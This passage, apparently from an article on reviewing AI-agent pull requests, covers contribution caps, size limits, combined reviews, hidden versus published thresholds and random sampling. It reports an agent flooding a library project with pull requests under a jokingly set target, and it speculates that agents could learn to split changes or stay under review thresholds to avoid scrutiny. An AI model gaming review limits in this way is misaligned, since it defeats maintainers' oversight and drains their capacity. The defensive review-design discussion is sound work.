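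Nagappan and colleagues attribute the weak Eclipse result to the project's development process. Windows developers could commit a change only after extensive tests and reviews, so repeated changes to a component probably meant that it kept having problems. Eclipse developers could commit at any time, which made repeated changes a weaker sign of trouble.

An agent that commits after every attempt is more like the Eclipse case, so a team should look for bursts of merged pull requests and ignore individual commits. In the invented week, the catalogue component has a burst on days 1 to 3. But if agents merge something into a busy component every day, the whole month becomes one burst. The method also predicts defects by component, so it can't show which of the three catalogue changes needs closer review.

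### Caps per source

A team can also restrict how many changes each source may submit, as Meta does with RADAR's daily caps on runbooks. GitHub's *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise* describes a setting that caps how many pull requests an outside contributor can have open at once. The cap includes pull requests opened by the contributor's agents but excludes drafts. People with write access to the repository are exempt, so the setting doesn't restrict a team's own developers.

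A size limit encourages contributors to submit more, smaller pull requests, while a cap on how many they can have open at once encourages fewer, larger ones. Together, a limit of 400 lines and a cap of three would let one contributor have at most 1,200 lines waiting for review. But a well-organised stack of four pull requests would exceed the cap, while four unrelated fragments submitted one after another would not.

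A cap can also become a target. In *Astra vs. The Boys*, Arnaldi describes how a maintainer of the Effect programming library asked a contributor, Kit Langton, not to send a hundred pull requests a day. Langton jokingly gave his agent a target of 99. The agent opened 91 on the first day, 84 on the second and 31 on the third, and the project ran out of capacity for automated tests.

Langton opened 207 pull requests over two weeks, and the project merged 195 of them. The maintainer said the findings were good but every pull request needed fixing up. Most seem to have dealt with separate bugs, so splitting them was useful, but they still overwhelmed the project. A total across all open pull requests would have revealed the problem sooner than any limit on the size of each one.

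### Reviewing the combined change

The most direct response to a split change is to review all the parts together. Git can produce a single diff between the code before part 1 and the code after part 4.

Splitting can still help even though someone has 1,200 lines to read again, because the second review can have a different purpose. Reviewers of each part check its lines, and one person then checks how the parts fit together and whether the finished feature works.

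GitHub's search example shows why that is worth doing. GitHub suggests different reviewers for different layers, such as a data owner for the product data and a designer for the display. It also raises the question of whether the search service should handle errors itself or pass them on. If the service's reviewer assumes that the chat assistant handles a failed search, and the assistant's reviewer assumes that the service does, customers will see a blank page. Only someone who looks at both parts can see the gap.

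Teams can save this combined review for tasks whose total passes a threshold. They should do it before they merge the last part or switch the feature on, while the early parts are still easy to change.

### A hidden flag or a published limit

People and agents can't aim for a threshold they don't know about, so a hidden flag keeps change sizes closer to what they would have been without it. The team can still compare those sizes with past data.

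A hidden limit can't encourage anyone to split work well, which is the main purpose of a size limit. With a published limit, a check can report early that a change is too long and suggest where to divide it. Rig Research's check does this when a change touches two parts of the program that belong in separate pull requests.

A size threshold may not stay secret. Developers will notice which changes get extra review, and an agent can read the threshold if the team stores it in the repository. Agents trained on review outcomes could learn to stay under a threshold without being told what it is. Nobody seems to have compared hidden and published size thresholds for code, so it is unclear how quickly secrecy would stop working.

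Random checks avoid the need for secrecy. A team could publish its 400-line limit and also announce that reviewers will closely examine 5% of the pull requests below it, chosen at random. Splitting a change into four parts would then raise the chance that reviewers pick at least one of them from 5% to

$$1 - 0.95^4 \approx 18.5\%$$

The sample would also show how often small changes are harmful. If that rate rises after the team introduces the limit, small size has become a less reliable sign of safety.
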